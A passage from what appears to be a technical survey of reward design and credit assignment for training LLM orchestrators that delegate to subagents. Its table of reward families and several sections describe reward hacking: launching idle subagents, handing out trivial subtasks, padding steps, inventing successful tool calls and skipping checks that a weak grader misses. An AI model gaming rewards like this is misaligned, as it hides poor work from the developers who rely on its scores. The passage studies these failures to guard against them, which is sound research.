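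### Rewarding delegation itself

Unlike the Conductor, Kimi K2.5 can do a task alone or launch subagents, and an outcome reward may not be enough to teach it to delegate. A model that has never practised delegation writes poor briefs and combines results badly, so its first attempts tend to score worse than working alone. Training then makes delegation rarer before the model has learned to do it well. The orchestrator ends up doing everything itself although it could delegate, which Moonshot calls serial collapse.

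To prevent this, Moonshot added two auxiliary rewards to the outcome reward:

reward = task performance + λ₁ × (launching subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subagents that finish).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each auxiliary term counts. The launch term makes the model try delegation often enough to learn it, but it also rewards launching subagents that do nothing. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The finish term is meant to counter this by rewarding completed subtasks.

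As a hypothetical example of how the terms interact, suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time with subagents, three quarters of its real subagents finish, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2. Late in training, practice has raised its success rate with subagents to 70%.

| What the orchestrator does | Early, outcome only | Early, with launch term | Early, with both terms | Late, both weights at zero |
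|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Really delegates | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Works alone, launches subagents that never finish | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Works alone, launches subagents with trivial tasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the outcome reward alone, working alone scores highest, and the model stops delegating. The launch term raises real delegation above working alone, but launching idle subagents scores higher still. The finish term puts real delegation ahead of subagents that never finish, but trivial subtasks always finish, so they score highest. With enough practice, real delegation overtakes trivial subtasks even with both bonuses in place, scoring 1.05 against 0.90. But the bonuses would still reward using subagents on tasks that one agent does just as well alone. Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training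 so that the final model optimizes only for task performance. If the weights reached zero too early, the model would still be at 0.40 and would return to working alone, and if they reached zero too late, it might have spent most of its training on trivial subtasks.

Moonshot also encouraged delegation without a bonus. It wrote training tasks that call for wide searches, several lines of reasoning or very long documents, and limited the number of steps. One agent working in series usually can't finish such a task within the limit, so the outcome reward itself favours delegation. This is harder to game than a reward for launching subagents, because the orchestrator gains nothing unless the subagents' work gets the task done. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. Throughout, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen, to avoid credit assignment problems.

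Moonshot tested the trained system on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, and scored it by item F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong items. The swarm of subagents scored 79.0% and the same model working alone scored 72.8%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, with the biggest savings at the highest scores. On BrowseComp the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%, but this gap overstates the gain from delegation. A single agent that cleared its context whenever it filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's lead came from having more room to read. The gap was similarly small for the next model, K2.6, which scored 86.3% as a swarm and 83.2% alone, according to NVIDIA's model card. Kimi's announcement of K2.6 describes a swarm of 300 subagents, up from 100. The help page, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, still listed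 the same three-part reward.

These results don't show that the auxiliary terms helped, because Moonshot compared the swarm with a single agent rather than with an orchestrator trained on results alone. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, so delegation may have become worthwhile without the bonus. But without the schedule for the weights, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise happened while the bonus was still on. Zhang found that the public report omits this schedule and gives too little detail about data, optimizer and ablations (runs that leave out one part to see what it contributes) for anyone to reproduce the training. The published swarm results cover scores and running time but not token use.

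Even the launch term is unclear. The technical report calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that it counts subagents. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speed-up over working in series, and the K2.6 help page lists "true parallelism achieved". The difference matters to anyone copying the formula, because an orchestrator can easily raise a count, but not a measured speed-up, by launching idle subagents.

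*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) trains agents that can launch copies of themselves. Each agent is rewarded for its own success, plus a bonus based on the share, rather than the number, of its direct subagents that succeed. With a bonus weight of 0.4, an agent that solves its task while three of its four subagents succeed receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the bonus counted successes, the same agent would receive 2.2 and could raise its reward by adding easy subtasks. Averaging caps the bonus at 0.4, although an agent can still get all of it by delegating a single trivial subtask.

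They used the bonus to get delegation started on a task that involved reading very long game transcripts. In a crafting game, where the untrained model already delegated occasionally and solved at least a few tasks that way, they set the bonus's weight to zero, and the agents still learned to use delegation to handle harder tasks than those in training. Before adding a bonus, a developer can easily check how often the untrained model delegates and whether it ever succeeds when it does.

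Another safeguard is to make the auxiliary reward conditional on success, as ToolOrchestra does with cost. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to plan and run tool calls in parallel, and part of its reward depends on whether its calls follow its own plan. The model could write a trivial plan and follow it perfectly, so they multiply this part by the score of the final answer. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way had the best average success on two tool-use tests, ahead of systems built on GPT-4.1. This condition would not fix the made-up example above, however, because it removes the bonuses only when the task fails. The orchestrator that works alone and launches trivial subtasks succeeds half the time and would still get the bonuses when it does, so its average reward would be 0.70, against about 0.54 for real delegation.

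### Scoring the plan without running the subagents

Every reward described so far, except the formatting checks, requires the whole team to run before the orchestrator learns anything. This takes a lot of compute, since a single attempt can involve dozens of subagents and GRPO needs several attempts at each task.

Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, replace most of those runs with a reward model called OrchRM, which scores the delegation itself. They start from intermediate material left by earlier team runs and turn it into pairs in which one way of organising the work won and another lost, so no person has to label anything. The reward model then learns a score for each plan according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches:

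probability that plan A beats plan B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A plan that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and a plan that scores three points higher should win 95% of the time. Once trained, the model can score a new plan without launching any subagents. Tsang and colleagues report that this cut the tokens used in training by up to a factor of ten. They also used the scores after training to guide the system when it spends extra computation on a problem, and accuracy improved by up to 8%. The gains held across mathematics, web-based question answering and questions that need several linked facts.

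ToolOrchestra and OrchRM solve different problems, so their results aren't directly comparable. ToolOrchestra's 37.1% and lower bills describe the finished orchestrator, while OrchRM's factor of ten describes the cost of training one. ToolOrchestra's reward reflects what happened in a run, such as a cheap model failing on the task or the run costing 80 cents. OrchRM's plan scorer can only estimate that plans of a certain kind tend to lose. It can favour a plan that includes a checking step, but it can't tell whether the checker opened the source or found anything. An orchestrator that trains against a fixed scorer for long enough will probably find plans that score well but fail. Running a sample of the plans in full, and retraining the scorer when its predictions drift from the results, would limit this but use more tokens.

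*Orchestra-o1* (2026) takes a similar shortcut, using a general-purpose model as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each of the orchestrator's decisions based on the correct answer, the subtasks so far and the decision an expert made at the same point. Two of the four scores are for format and have a weight of 0.1 each, while the choice of tool has a weight of 0.2 and the quality of the decision 0.6. This gives feedback on every decision at little cost, but it presumably steers the orchestrator towards the expert's way of dividing work, even where another way would work as well.

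*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* is a compromise between the two approaches. It still runs the subagents, but it uses their reports as a training signal as well as the result at the end of the task. This helps with the long wait for feedback, though the signal is then only as reliable as the reports.

### How orchestrators game each reward

Zhang's survey sorts rewards for teams of agents into eight families and names the main hacking risk of each. Earlier published work had reported all five of the recurring failures that the survey identifies and directly measured at least two. The table below combines Zhang's families with the cost and speed rewards, whose weaknesses follow from their formulas.

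| What the reward pays for | How an orchestrator or its team games it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final result | Neglects whatever the grader misses; idle subagents share the credit for others' work | A grader with a higher detection rate |
| Each subagent's own result | Assigns subtasks that are easy to pass and leaves the hard part undone | Tie the payment to the whole task |
| Launching subagents | Launches idle ones (spurious parallelism) | Pay for a share, not a count; reduce the weight to zero |
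| Subagents that finish | Hands out trivial subtasks | Reduce the weight to zero |
| Good-looking steps along the way | Pads the work with steps that score well | Pay only if the task succeeds |
| Tool calls | Makes redundant calls or invents successful ones | Pay only if the task succeeds |
| Messages or debate, as a model judges them | Writes longer messages; a judge from the same model family drifts along with the agents | A check outside language models, such as a proof checker |
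| Low cost | Gives up early, uses weak models, skips checks | Pay for savings only on solved tasks |
| Speed, in critical steps | Runs extra parallel subagents for free, drops the final check | Charge for total tokens as well |
| A weighted mix of these | Raises whichever term is easiest | Make the outcome the largest term |

Most of the remedies depend on an accurate outcome reward. Rewarding tool calls or savings only when the task succeeds works as long as the grader can tell success from failure. If the grader rarely detects failures, an orchestrator can collect every conditional bonus in the table for incorrect work.

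Zhang also notes that methods with many process rewards typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. Zhang hypothesizes that this is because each extra term is another thing to game, but the baselines differ too much to settle the question.

### Setting the weights

In the work that Zhang reviewed up to May 2026, developers tuned the weights of every mixed reward by hand. No method adjusted them automatically during training, and no theory explained when or how fast to reduce an auxiliary weight. *Orchestra-o1* set its weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 by trial and from the observation that the model already did fairly well on format.

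A reward term with a small weight can still outweigh the outcome if it varies widely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each launched subagent earns 0.1, and the attempts in a group launch between 0 and 30 subagents. Correctness can then change the total by 1, while launching can change it by 3. More recent work by Liu and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues avoids this by rescaling each term separately within the group before adding them up, so that the weights control how much each term counts. Yue and colleagues give the highest weight to the outcome. Using this method with a reward for performance, cost and well-formed plans, Liu and colleagues beat the strongest earlier systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven tests while getting 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance for the money.

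Rescaling erases the size of cost differences. Liu and colleagues take the difference between a decision's cost and the average cost of the alternatives from the same point, then divide it by the spread. With two alternatives, the cheaper one scores about +1 and the other about −1, whether they cost $1.00 and $1.01 or $1 and $10. ToolOrchestra's scale from worst to best also hides how far apart the costs are. Contract theory would recommend charging the orchestrator the true cost of its tokens, which neither design does. An orchestrator trained on rescaled costs may give up real quality to save a cent. Leaving the cost in unscaled dollars would avoid this, but the developer would then have to set a dollar value on a correct answer.

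Su and colleagues let the user choose the reward weights. During training they vary the prices, the available tools and the weights, and describe the weights to the orchestrator in a written instruction, such as a preference for local search to protect privacy. The orchestrator learns to respond to whatever weights it receives, so the developer doesn't have to commit to one set. But few users will have a considered view on how much accuracy to trade for speed.

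A different part of Moonshot's report gives the clearest rule for switching a term on and off. Its engineers had noticed that a model trained under a rigid token budget learns to cut its reasoning short and can't make use of more tokens later. Their method, Toggle, alternates between phases with and without a budget. In the budget phase, the limit applies only to problems that the model already solves more often than a set threshold. The budget is set from the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible loss of performance. Moonshot also reports that "repeated verifications" became much rarer, which it counts as removing redundancy. Its tests had answers that a program could check, so they would have revealed any loss of accuracy on those problems. They can't show whether the model lost a habit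 that matters on work like the semiconductor report, where nothing else would catch the error.

Toggle applies to a single model's reasoning, but the same idea could set the schedule for a launch bonus. GRPO already collects several attempts at each task, so a developer could compare attempts that delegated with those that didn't, using the outcome reward alone, and start reducing the bonus for a type of task once delegation scores higher. Moonshot has not published its schedule, so it may already do something like this.

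## Dividing credit between the orchestrator and its subagents

Whatever the reward formula, a team of agents usually gets a single grade for its finished report. The training algorithm has to turn that grade into separate adjustments for the orchestrator and each subagent, and if it credits the wrong agent, it reinforces the wrong behavior. Process rewards avoid some of this work by grading steps directly, but they add more reward terms that agents can exploit. The alternative is to keep the outcome reward and work out afterwards which agents earned it.

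### What one grade leaves out

Zhang argues that the signal for each decision weakens as runs get longer, because the more decisions a run contains, the less of the result any one of them usually explains. Zhang doesn't say how quickly it weakens, which would depend on the task. Suppose half of a team's runs pass, and some decision, such as opening an original filing, raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points. To notice the effect, a developer needs about 200 runs with that decision and 200 without it. If the decision raises the rate by only 1 point, the developer needs about 20,000 of each. Most academic methods train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, whereas Moonshot reports up to 1,500 for Kimi K2.5, so Zhang suspects that academic results overstate how well these methods would work at industrial scale.

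Decisions also differ greatly in importance. One message pointing out that a plan can't work may save a 1,500-step run, but splitting credit equally gives it the same weight as a routine message.

It is also hard to assign credit for the decision to launch a subagent, because a successful run with a subagent doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Comparing the average results of runs with and without subagents is not a reliable test, because if the orchestrator delegates mainly on hard tasks, delegation will look harmful. A fair comparison requires trying both options from the same point in the same run, but ordinary training tries only one.

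### Giving every agent the same reward

The method that takes the least compute gives the whole team's reward to every agent. It needs no extra runs, but it allows free-riding, since a subagent whose report nobody used gets the same credit as the one that found the decisive filing. If the unused subagent ran one search and returned two lines, training makes that behaviour more likely.

Freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did with K2.5, removes the need to decide how much credit each subagent deserves. It also keeps the subagents' behaviour fixed while the orchestrator learns. What the orchestrator learns can carry over to other subagents. Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator with 7-billion-parameter subagents, then tested it with GPT-5-mini in their place. It still beat every other system they compared, scoring 45.7% on GAIA, a test of research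 and tool use, against 43.1% for the runner-up. But freezing doesn't fix the subagents' own weaknesses, so the orchestrator can only learn to work around them.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained both together. Their lead agent and subagents are copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each with its own context. The lead can do nothing except launch subagents, up to ten at a time, and the subagents search the web and report back. Every agent in a run receives the same GRPO adjustment,

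A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the run's reward and μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation. Xu and colleagues avoided anything finer on purpose, because they thought complicated credit schemes might invite reward hacking.

As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues average the adjustments to the model over the agents in each run instead of adding them up. A run with ten subagents contains eleven agents and a run with two contains three, so adding would give the larger run almost four times as much influence on the model. They say averaging reduces a common failure in which the lead keeps launching subagents without improving the answer. Averaging removes the benefit of padding the team but doesn't penalize it.

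On WideSearch, the trained team scored 40.0% on item F1, against 31.2% for the same team before training and 28.1% for a single agent trained on the same data. The team nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 working alone, a model about 170 times its size. But it got every cell right in only 0.4% of tables, against 0.3% for the single agent. Training took about 3,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and running the agents took nearly 90% of the time in each training step.

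Xu and colleagues swapped the trained model into one role at a time. Using it for only the lead or only the subagents improved item F1 by similar amounts, and using it for both improved F1 the most. Freezing the subagents would therefore have lost much of the gain, at least with a model this small. A developer whose subagents are already strong, or belong to someone else, has less to lose by freezing them. Xu and colleagues concede that their shared reward can't distinguish a flawed plan by the lead from a mistake by a subagent.

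A shared reward can also treat agents unfairly because of when the orchestrator calls them. Suppose it calls a fact-checking subagent only when a draft looks weak. Of 20 attempts, 16 succeed, but only one of the five that used the checker does. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the checker's normalized reward is +0.5 for its one success and −2 for each of its four failures. That averages −1.5, mostly because the checker was given the hard cases.

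Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, compare each agent only with itself:

A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ,

where μₖ and σₖ come only from the steps in which agent *k* was active. The checker's own average is 0.2, so its success now earns +2 and each failure −0.5, which averages to zero. Feng and colleagues show that a single baseline inflates the squared size of an agent's updates by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

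which is 3.25 for this checker. Updates that large can destabilise training for the whole team. Correcting them takes no extra runs, and it improved average results over plain GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on multi-step search. It helps with scale only. Two subagents that were active in all the same runs still get the same credit, whichever of them did the work.

### Three subagents, two of them redundant

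To divide credit, a developer has to ask what would have happened without each agent. Suppose a semiconductor report must state when a planned factory will open and how large a subsidy it received. The orchestrator sends subagents A and B to look up the opening date and C to find the subsidy. All three return correct answers, and the report passes. It would also have passed with only one of A and B, but not without C.

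A difference reward is the team's result minus its result without the agent:

credit of A = R(everyone) − R(everyone except A).

Without A, the report still has the date from B, so A's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. B gets 0 for the same reason, and C gets 1. Calculating each subagent's credit takes one extra run, or less if the developer only deletes that subagent's report and has the orchestrator rewrite the answer.

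The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages an agent's contribution over every team it could have joined:

φ(A) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with A) − v(S) ).

Here *n* is the number of subagents, the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include A, and v is the result a group achieves. It is easier to imagine the subagents joining one by one in every possible order, and to give each subagent credit equal to the fraction of orders in which it turns failure into success. Three subagents can join in six orders. C completes the report in four of them (A-B-C, B-A-C, A-C-B and B-C-A), A completes it in C-A-B, and B completes it in C-B-A. So A and B get 1/6 each and C gets 2/3.

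| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The Shapley values give credit for finding the date, which the report needed. They also always add up to the team's result, whereas the difference rewards do so here only by coincidence. With A and C alone, each would get a difference reward of 1, for a total of 2. But calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every possible group of subagents, which is 8 groups for three subagents and 1,024 for ten. Zhang adds that nobody has settled how to define the values when the orchestrator decides how many agents exist.

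Difference rewards are therefore the practical choice. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used them to train pairs in which one agent thinks and the other solves. Results on mathematics often improved, but the gains varied across models and datasets. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a system named after Shapley values. However, SHARP computes a subagent's credit as the result with that subagent minus the result with its report masked, so in the example it would give credits of 0, 0 and 1.

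SHARP adds this credit to the shared reward and a small reward for valid tool calls. Computing it for every subagent raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking several facts, rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, and token use fell from about 9,100 to 8,300 per question. The test had 200 questions, so the gain is about seven or eight questions. Accuracy was 48.00% when only the subagents received credit and 47.60% when only the orchestrator did, so most of the gain appeared when both received credit.

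Even after this training, only 13% of subagent calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The rest, more than four in five, had zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these calls could be redundant or neutral. Zero credit is ambiguous, though, because A and B also get zero. An orchestrator that treated every zero-credit call as useless would stop sending anyone to find the opening date, and the report would fail.

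Negative credit can also be misleading. In one of SHARP's examples of a harmful subagent, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The subagent correctly reported that formal parties didn't yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. When the subagent's report was masked, the orchestrator guessed "Democratic-Republican", which was marked correct. Every method here divides up the team's grade, so any grading error carries over into the credit.

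### Was it worth hiring both?

The orchestrator needs to learn to hire only one of A and B, but none of the three rows in the table shows this directly. The shared reward encourages it to hire both, while the difference rewards make neither look worth hiring. The Shapley values give A and B a credit of 1/6 each, so if each subagent costs 0.1, both look worth hiring.

The orchestrator has to compare whole teams to get the right answer. With perfect searches, A and C together earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and adding B lowers that to 0.7. C alone earns −0.1. The first search for the date therefore adds a net 0.9, and the second subtracts 0.1.

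Now suppose that A and B are each right only 80% of the time, independently, and that C is always right. If the orchestrator investigates whenever A and B disagree and always settles the matter correctly, the report fails only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time.

| Team | Pass rate, searches always right | After costs | Pass rate, A and B right 80% of the time | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
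| C alone | 0% | −0.10 | 0% | −0.10 |
| A and C | 100% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 100% | 0.70 | 96% | 0.66 |

The duplicate search is now worth running as a check. Each investigation subtracts 0.1, but only 32% of runs include one, so the average loss is about 0.03 per run and B is still narrowly worth hiring.

This depends on how the orchestrator handles the disagreement. If it picks one of the two dates at random, the pass rate is 64% + 16% = 80%, the same as with A alone, so the money spent on B is wasted. The benefit also shrinks if A and B tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when both run the same model and read the same websites. If B is wrong 60% of the time when A is wrong, the pass rate with both is 88%, and the team earns 0.58 after costs, less than A and C earn without B. For a second search to work as a check, the orchestrator should probably use a different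 model or a different kind of source.

Difference rewards handle this case better than the error-free one. B earns credit only in runs where A is wrong and B is right, so its average credit is 0.16, which is exactly what B adds to the pass rate. But a trainer has to average over many runs to see this, because the check looks useless in the 64% of runs where both are right.

SHARP's credit for the orchestrator is more worrying, because a formula meant to discourage useless subagents can also discourage checking. This credit is the average of the subagents' positive credits, multiplied by a weight λ. With A and C alone, both subagents are indispensable whenever the report passes, so the average is 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest, or 0.80 overall. Adding B lowers the average to about 0.43, because at least one of the three subagents always gets no credit. SHARP gives the shared result and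 the orchestrator's credit the same weight of 0.9. The duplicate search therefore lowers the orchestrator's expected reward unless λ is below about 0.43, even though it raises the pass rate from 80% to 96%.

### Replaying part of a run

Another drawback of removing an agent is that the agents that would have read its message find an empty space instead, which may never happen in a normal run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this can shift the credit by an amount that extra runs don't reduce. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

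Their method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. The program resets a recorded run to the moment before the message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job several times from each one. The credit is

credit of a message = average result after it − average result after the alternatives.

Suppose the orchestrator could send either of two briefs. If three of four runs succeed after the first and one of four after the second, the first gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. Malenfant uses replay in a similar way, crediting a query only when it improves the later reward by more than its cost.

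Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a pair of agents, one that plans and one that writes the solution, with eight results per problem. Reusing two versions of the plan meant the eight results took ten messages instead of the sixteen needed for separate runs. With a tight limit of 512 tokens, the trained pair solved 82.8% of the 500 math problems in MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a pair trained on one shared score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by only 2.3 points on average over four tests, about 1.1 points more than a standard method that trains a second model to predict credit.

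C3's credit assignments were also unreliable in some longer workflows. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for each decision in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message in each workflow, with four alternatives and four reruns of each, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Switching between first messages typically changed the chance of success by about 28 percentage points in the two-agent chain but by only about 5 in the ten-agent chain, where the noise in an average of four reruns was about 22 points. On those figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 reruns per alternative, instead of four, to match the reliability of the two-agent chain.

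Length alone doesn't explain the scores, since a four-turn workflow scored 0.46 and a three-agent chain scored 0.16. The first agent in the ten-agent chain mostly reads the problem, so it has few ways to help or hurt the result. A developer can first run this split-half test on each kind of decision, then use replays where the choice of message makes a difference.

Replay also requires a complete record of whatever affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory and which agent acts next. A search engine that returns different results the next day only adds noise, as long as the rerun draws its results in the same way. But if a subagent has sent an email or changed a live database, restoring the text doesn't undo that, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases.

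E³-Orch, by Liu and colleagues, applies replay to an orchestrator's decisions. In each round, the orchestrator sets a milestone, plans the subtasks to reach it, assigns them to frozen subagents and reads the results. Training starts with two complete runs of a task. The program picks milestones or plans at random, keeps everything before that point, and has the orchestrator write four alternatives. The team then carries each alternative through to the end. Two passes of this produce up to 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 additional runs per task. Each decision gets its success and cost scores from the runs that follow it.

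When Liu and colleagues replaced the branches with independent runs, scores fell from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics, from 66.5 to 62.3 on simulated household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2 to 10.0 on research questions, while token use rose by 13 to 33%. Branching limits the extra computation because each branch repeats only what comes after the decision. Training took 36 hours, against 41 for AgentFlow, a rival method that always runs tasks from the start. Removing the milestones, so that the orchestrator planned the whole task at once, lowered scores even more on mathematics and the simulated tasks. That change affected how the orchestrator worked as well as how it received credit, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from worse credit.

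Of these methods, branching comes closest to answering the question about A and B, because the orchestrator can try a plan with both and a plan with only one from the same point. If the searches are always right, both plans always succeed and the cost score correctly favours the plan with only one. If each search is wrong 20% of the time, a few branches can easily give the wrong answer. With four runs of each plan, there is about a 35% chance that all eight succeed, and the cost score then favours the plan without the check. Training would correct this over many tasks only if the reward for passing is large enough to outweigh those cases. Liu and colleagues give performance ten times the weight of cost, which helps.

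### When the orchestrator is to blame

In the earlier example of a subagent that cites a nonexistent subsidy law, the orchestrator shares the blame if a better decision, based on what it knew at the time, would probably have prevented the error without excessive time or expense. A developer can often find out by rerunning the step with one thing changed.

| Change to the rerun | Result | Who should learn from the error |
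|---|---|---|
| Same subagent, clearer brief | The error mostly disappears | The orchestrator, for a bad brief |
| Different subagent, same brief | The error mostly disappears | The orchestrator, if it had reason to expect this |
| Same report, plus a check | The check finds the error cheaply | The orchestrator for not checking, and the subagent for the error |
| Nothing | The subagent is usually right | The subagent |
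| Nothing, after a broken tool recovers | The error disappears | Neither |

Suppose an orchestrator's brief tells a subagent to "name the law behind the factory's subsidy", but the money came from a company tax deal. The subagent invents a law in eight of ten reruns, and in only one of ten after the orchestrator adds "say so if there is no such law". The brief then caused most of the problem, so the orchestrator should get most of the blame, even though it wrote nothing false itself.

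Choosing the wrong subagent is the orchestrator's fault only if it could have known better. E³-Orch gives its orchestrator a profile of each subagent that ranks it by ability and cost. During training, the share of work that went to the cheaper, weaker subagent rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics but fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks, so the orchestrator was evidently learning which tasks the weaker one could handle. If a profile wrongly describes a subagent as good at legal research, whoever wrote the profile is to blame for the first mistake. But if the orchestrator keeps a record of the subagent's reports and still chooses it after several bad ones, the orchestrator is at fault.

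Whether an orchestrator should have checked a report is harder to judge when it didn't, because checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. For example, a tenth of a subagent's legal citations might be wrong, and a wrong one might make the report worthless to the user. If looking up the law reliably exposes a fake and uses resources worth 2% of the report's value, the orchestrator should do it. If the lookup uses 20%, skipping it is reasonable, and training shouldn't punish the orchestrator for the one time in ten that the citation is wrong. An orchestrator that skips the 2% check has made a mistake even if the citation turns out to be correct, although an outcome reward will reinforce that choice.

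The shares of blame for a failure don't have to add up to one. If the subagent could have avoided inventing the law and the orchestrator could have caught it, both made bad decisions and both can learn from the failure. Zhang warns that when a developer combines several credit methods, two of them may reward the same message and reinforce it more than it deserves. The developer should therefore decide which method trains each decision, for instance using branches for the orchestrator's plans and per-agent normalisation for the subagents.

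## Making it worthwhile to check subagents' work

An orchestrator learns to check its subagents' work only if checking raises its reward, whichever method assigns the credit. When the reward is for results, whether checking raises it depends on the detection rate, and a developer can calculate how high that rate must be.

### How much the grader has to notice

Suppose an orchestrator delegates ten subtasks. Each result is wrong with probability 0.1, and the final result is right only if all ten are. Without checks, the final result is right 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Checking a subtask's result uses 1 unit of a resource the reward penalizes, such as tokens or time, and leads the orchestrator to correct 80% of errors, which cuts each subtask's error rate to 0.02. Ten checks use 10 units and raise the success rate to 0.98¹⁰ = 82%, a gain of 46.8 percentage points.

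If a right result is worth 100, the user should gladly pay for all ten checks. The orchestrator, however, earns 100 whenever the grader passes the result, and the grader sometimes passes a wrong one. If D is the detection rate, the orchestrator can expect

without checks: 100 × (1 − 0.651 × D)

with ten checks: 100 × (1 − 0.183 × D) − 10,

where 0.651 and 0.183 are the probabilities that the final result is wrong. The difference between the two is

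gain from checking = 46.8 × D − 10,

which is positive only if the grader notices more than about 21% of wrong results.

| Detection rate | Reward without checks | Reward with ten checks | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 90.0 | −10.0 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 88.2 | −5.3 |
| 20% | 87.0 | 86.3 | −0.6 |
| 25% | 83.7 | 85.4 | +1.7 |
| 50% | 67.4 | 80.9 | +13.4 |
| 100% | 34.9 | 71.7 | +36.8 |

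At a detection rate of 10%, the grader passes 93% of unchecked results, although only 35% of unchecked results are right. A developer who watched the pass rate would think the orchestrator was nearly reliable.

The general rule is that checking pays if

D > cost of the checks / (reward for passing × rise in the success rate).

If the reward doesn't penalize using tokens or time and no budget limits them, any detection rate above zero is enough to make checking worthwhile. This is consistent with the Conductor, which came to use verifiers under a reward with no such penalty.

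Rewarding the orchestrator for each finished subtask gives it no incentive to check subagents' work, as the multitask result predicts. Even if a perfect grader inspected every subtask and gave a reward of 10 for each correct one, checking would not be worthwhile, because each check would raise the expected reward by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 but cost 1. A reward for the whole result works better here because a single error makes the orchestrator lose the full reward of 100.

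An all-or-nothing reward also makes each check more valuable when the other subtasks are checked too. The first check raises the success rate by 3.1 points, and the tenth raises it by 6.7. At a detection rate of 25%, ten checks raise the overall reward by 1.7, but one to six checks lower it. An orchestrator that rarely checks, and only occasionally tries one more check during training, could therefore learn not to check at all. The gain is also small compared with the noise, since each run's reward is either 100 or zero. The detection rate probably has to be well above the threshold for training to reliably teach the orchestrator to check.

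A developer can lower the threshold by raising the stakes. If a result that the grader catches costs the orchestrator 100 instead of earning nothing, the gain from checking doubles to 93.7 × D and the threshold falls to about 11%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) solves the same rule for the size of the bonus. The cheapest bonus that makes extra effort worthwhile is

w = c / (s × Δ),

where c is the cost of the effort, Δ is the rise in the success rate and s is the strength of verification. With a cost of 10 and a rise of 0.468, the bonus has to be 21 if verification is perfect, 107 if its strength is 0.2 and 427 if it is 0.05. As verification weakens towards zero, the necessary bonus grows without limit. The paper advises teams that cannot verify outcomes not to buy more capable models, and teams that can to strengthen the incentives on cheap models before upgrading.

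### What the threshold takes for granted

The 21% threshold applies only if the grader never rejects a right result. If it rejects right results with probability F, the gain from checking depends on D − F instead of D. A grader that catches 40% of wrong results and rejects 20% of right ones gives slightly too little reason to check, because the difference is only 20%, even though its detection rate is nearly twice the threshold.

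The figure also assumes that checks do no harm. If checking leads the orchestrator to overturn 2% of right answers, ten checks raise the success rate only to 68%, and the threshold rises to about 30%. An orchestrator that overturns about one right answer in eleven gets no benefit from checking.

The detection rate has to apply to the errors that the checks would correct. A grader might catch every dead link in the semiconductor report but never notice a misread forecast. Its average detection rate could be high, yet the orchestrator would earn no reward for checking the forecasts. This is the multitask problem again, within a single grade.

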